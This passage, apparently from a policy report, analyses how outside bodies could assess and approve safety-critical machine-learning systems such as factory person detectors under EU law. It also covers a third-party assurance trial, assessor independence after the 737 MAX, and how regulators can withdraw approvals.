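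The manufacturer must first determine whether it needs a notified body. The Machinery Regulation requires one for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, but doesn't define the phrase. It could cover any model that developed its behaviour during training, or only one that keeps learning in the factory. Under the second reading, the maker of a detector whose model is fixed after training might avoid an outside assessment. Locherer and colleagues want lawmakers to settle which reading applies.

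If the detector does need a notified body, the manufacturer can choose from three routes:

- The notified body examines a sample and its documents, and the manufacturer then makes sure that every copy matches.
- The notified body assesses the manufacturer's quality management system.
- The notified body examines the individual unit that the manufacturer wants to sell.

The first and third routes lean towards the system perspective, and the second leans towards the process perspective. All three lead to the same CE mark, so a factory that buys the detector can't tell which kind of evidence supports the mark. For software, checking that each copy matches the sample is easy, but it would probably miss a dangerous fault because the sample would have the same fault.

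Locherer and colleagues then add an assessment under the AI Act, in which the notified body can inspect the training data, ask for more evidence, get access to the model and, if necessary, require retraining. They wrote before the 2026 amendment, under which a manufacturer in principle no longer needs separate assessments under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. This removes some duplication. However, the amendment lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission has to carry over into the Machinery Regulation, and the provisions on access to data and models are not among them. Unless the Commission preserves them another way, a notified body may have to assess a learned component with less right to examine its data and model.

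The assessment is also difficult. A standard test might require a sensor to detect a black cylinder. An assessor can learn a lot about a simple light sensor from this test, but a trained model can learn to recognise the cylinder and still miss a kneeling worker. Assessors have no harmonised standard for judging the evidence for a learned component. There may be too few notified bodies, because a national authority must first examine and designate each one for this work. Smaller manufacturers may struggle to pay for the tools and staff.

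Monitoring is also a problem because the manufacturer doesn't own the factories where its detector is used. It would need a way to collect data from its customers' machines and update them, which Locherer and colleagues say may not always be possible or desirable. A car company that operates its own fleet doesn't have this difficulty.

Their main proposal is an "efficient assurance argument", a safety case that an assessor can check piece by piece without testing the whole system again. Neither law requires a safety case. Each claim in the argument would be precise enough to measure, the models and assumptions would be simple enough to examine, and the developer would reuse tools and methods that assessors already know. During operation, a safety performance indicator could flag when the detector misses a person five times in a row. If the detector took 30 frames a second and missed 5% of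 them at random, this would happen about once in every 30 hours that a person was in view. Several such runs in one shift would be good evidence that the misses cluster and that the claim about the detector is false.

Another suggestion is that certification bodies build realistic test datasets and keep them secret, which would solve the problem of the cylinder. The body would need thousands of varied cases and would have to replace some after each failed attempt so that manufacturers couldn't gradually learn what the test contains. The cost is substantial, but several manufacturers could share it, which makes this one of the more practical ideas for outside assessment.

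Other groups have studied the same kind of product. Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Person Detection* notes that technical and legislative challenges still keep AI out of safety-critical industrial settings. *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026) is a conceptual study of approval under functional safety standards.

### Should an outsider have to approve?

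A company's release board works for a business that has spent years on the product and loses money every month it waits. An outside assessor has less reason than the board to overlook a weak claim. A public authority also has to answer to people who never chose the risk, such as cyclists near a robotaxi or workers near a forklift, and it can hold every company to the same minimum standard. If companies alone decide, the most careful developer may lose business to a rival with lower standards.

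Outside assessors are not always as independent as they look. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies, which compete for the work. Before the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, it delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, partly because they knew the aircraft best. An assessor who lacks the time or skill to examine a system tends to rely on the developer's account of it, and the public may trust the approval more than it deserves.

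The shortage of skilled people also makes approval slower. If 100 manufacturers applied, each assessment took one expert six months, and ten experts were available, the last manufacturer would wait five years. A regulator could shorten the queue by reserving full assessments for systems that could kill people and have no simple fallback, and letting manufacturers certify the rest themselves. This would be better than making every review shallower, which would defeat the purpose of the reviews.

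### A trial of third-party assurance

There is little direct evidence on how well outside assessment of AI works. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a method and its trial on two systems. An assessor interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, collects data, code and documents, and grades both process and outcomes from "lagging" to "industry-leading" at each stage of the system's life. The final report gives one of four overall grades. Assessors give the lowest grade when they didn't get enough access to judge, so a company can't get a better grade by withholding evidence.

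The first pilot was a tool that tagged business documents at a large private firm. The team interviewed four employees after the firm had withdrawn the tool. It learned that managers had pushed for an AI project with little evidence that it was feasible, and that the developers had not properly consulted the intended users. One employee described "building something that no one was asking for". The second pilot was a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, which was still testing it. The team interviewed seven people there, including a user who said there was no way to get concrete information on how the model affected people later on. Both projects had lost knowledge when staff left, and three successive teams had worked on the housing tool.

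These are real problems, and a test of model accuracy would have missed them. But neither system was safety-critical, and the team didn't collect data, performance results or documentation in either pilot. The team therefore tried out the interviews about process, but not the examination of outcomes meant to complement them. Kim and colleagues also don't try to show that a better process leads to a better system. They acknowledge that outsiders can rarely get evidence about outcomes unless the law requires it.

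The team also interviewed six experts from financial services, the car industry and a non-profit organisation. Most found the method comprehensive and thought trained assessors could use it. They disagreed about how often assessors would make mistakes, and some warned that differences in skill and judgement could lead to severe errors in high-risk cases. A lawyer at a large car company could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams know the business and the system better. Others thought a version for each industry would make companies more willing.

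The experts heard a ten-minute presentation and didn't use the method, so their approval is weak evidence that it works. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the centre that helped fund the research. The lawyer's comment is more informative, because it suggests that voluntary assessment will attract few of the companies that most need it. If governments want outside assessment of safety-critical AI, they will probably have to require it and give assessors a legal right to access the data and the model.

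Kim and colleagues recommend bringing in assessors early, when problems are cheaper to fix and people still remember why they made their decisions. For a driverless car, an assessor could challenge the list of hazards before the company collects millions of images. This could make the final review shorter, but someone who has advised on a design for two years may find it hard to reject, so a different person should make the final decision.

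### Stopping a system after approval

An authority that approved a system has to admit a possible mistake before it can withdraw the approval, so it helps if other bodies can act without waiting for it. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, China's aviation authority grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, and EASA followed the next day. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, grounded it on March 13. In the United States, the NTSB is separate from the agencies that regulate transport, but it can only recommend changes.

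In some ways, it is easier to decide well whether to stop a system than whether to approve it. Before release, an assessor has to judge failures that may happen once in millions of miles. After release, a regulator may need only a handful of similar incidents to see that something is wrong. But the regulator needs records of those incidents, and the unions' forklift kept none. The UN's requirements for a recorder and in-service reports are therefore valuable even for a car that an authority examined thoroughly before release.

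Regulators also hesitate to stop a service that people depend on. If a hospital has reorganised its night shift around a bleed detector, an immediate ban could delay treatment for some patients while protecting others. An authority can act early more easily if it can remove part of a permission, as California did when it closed its freeways to Waymo but left the company's cars on city streets. Approvals could specify such parts in advance, for instance by authorising a detector separately for each type of scanner or for use without a radiologist on duty. The authority could then withdraw permission for unsupervised use at night while the hospital kept using the detector during the day.
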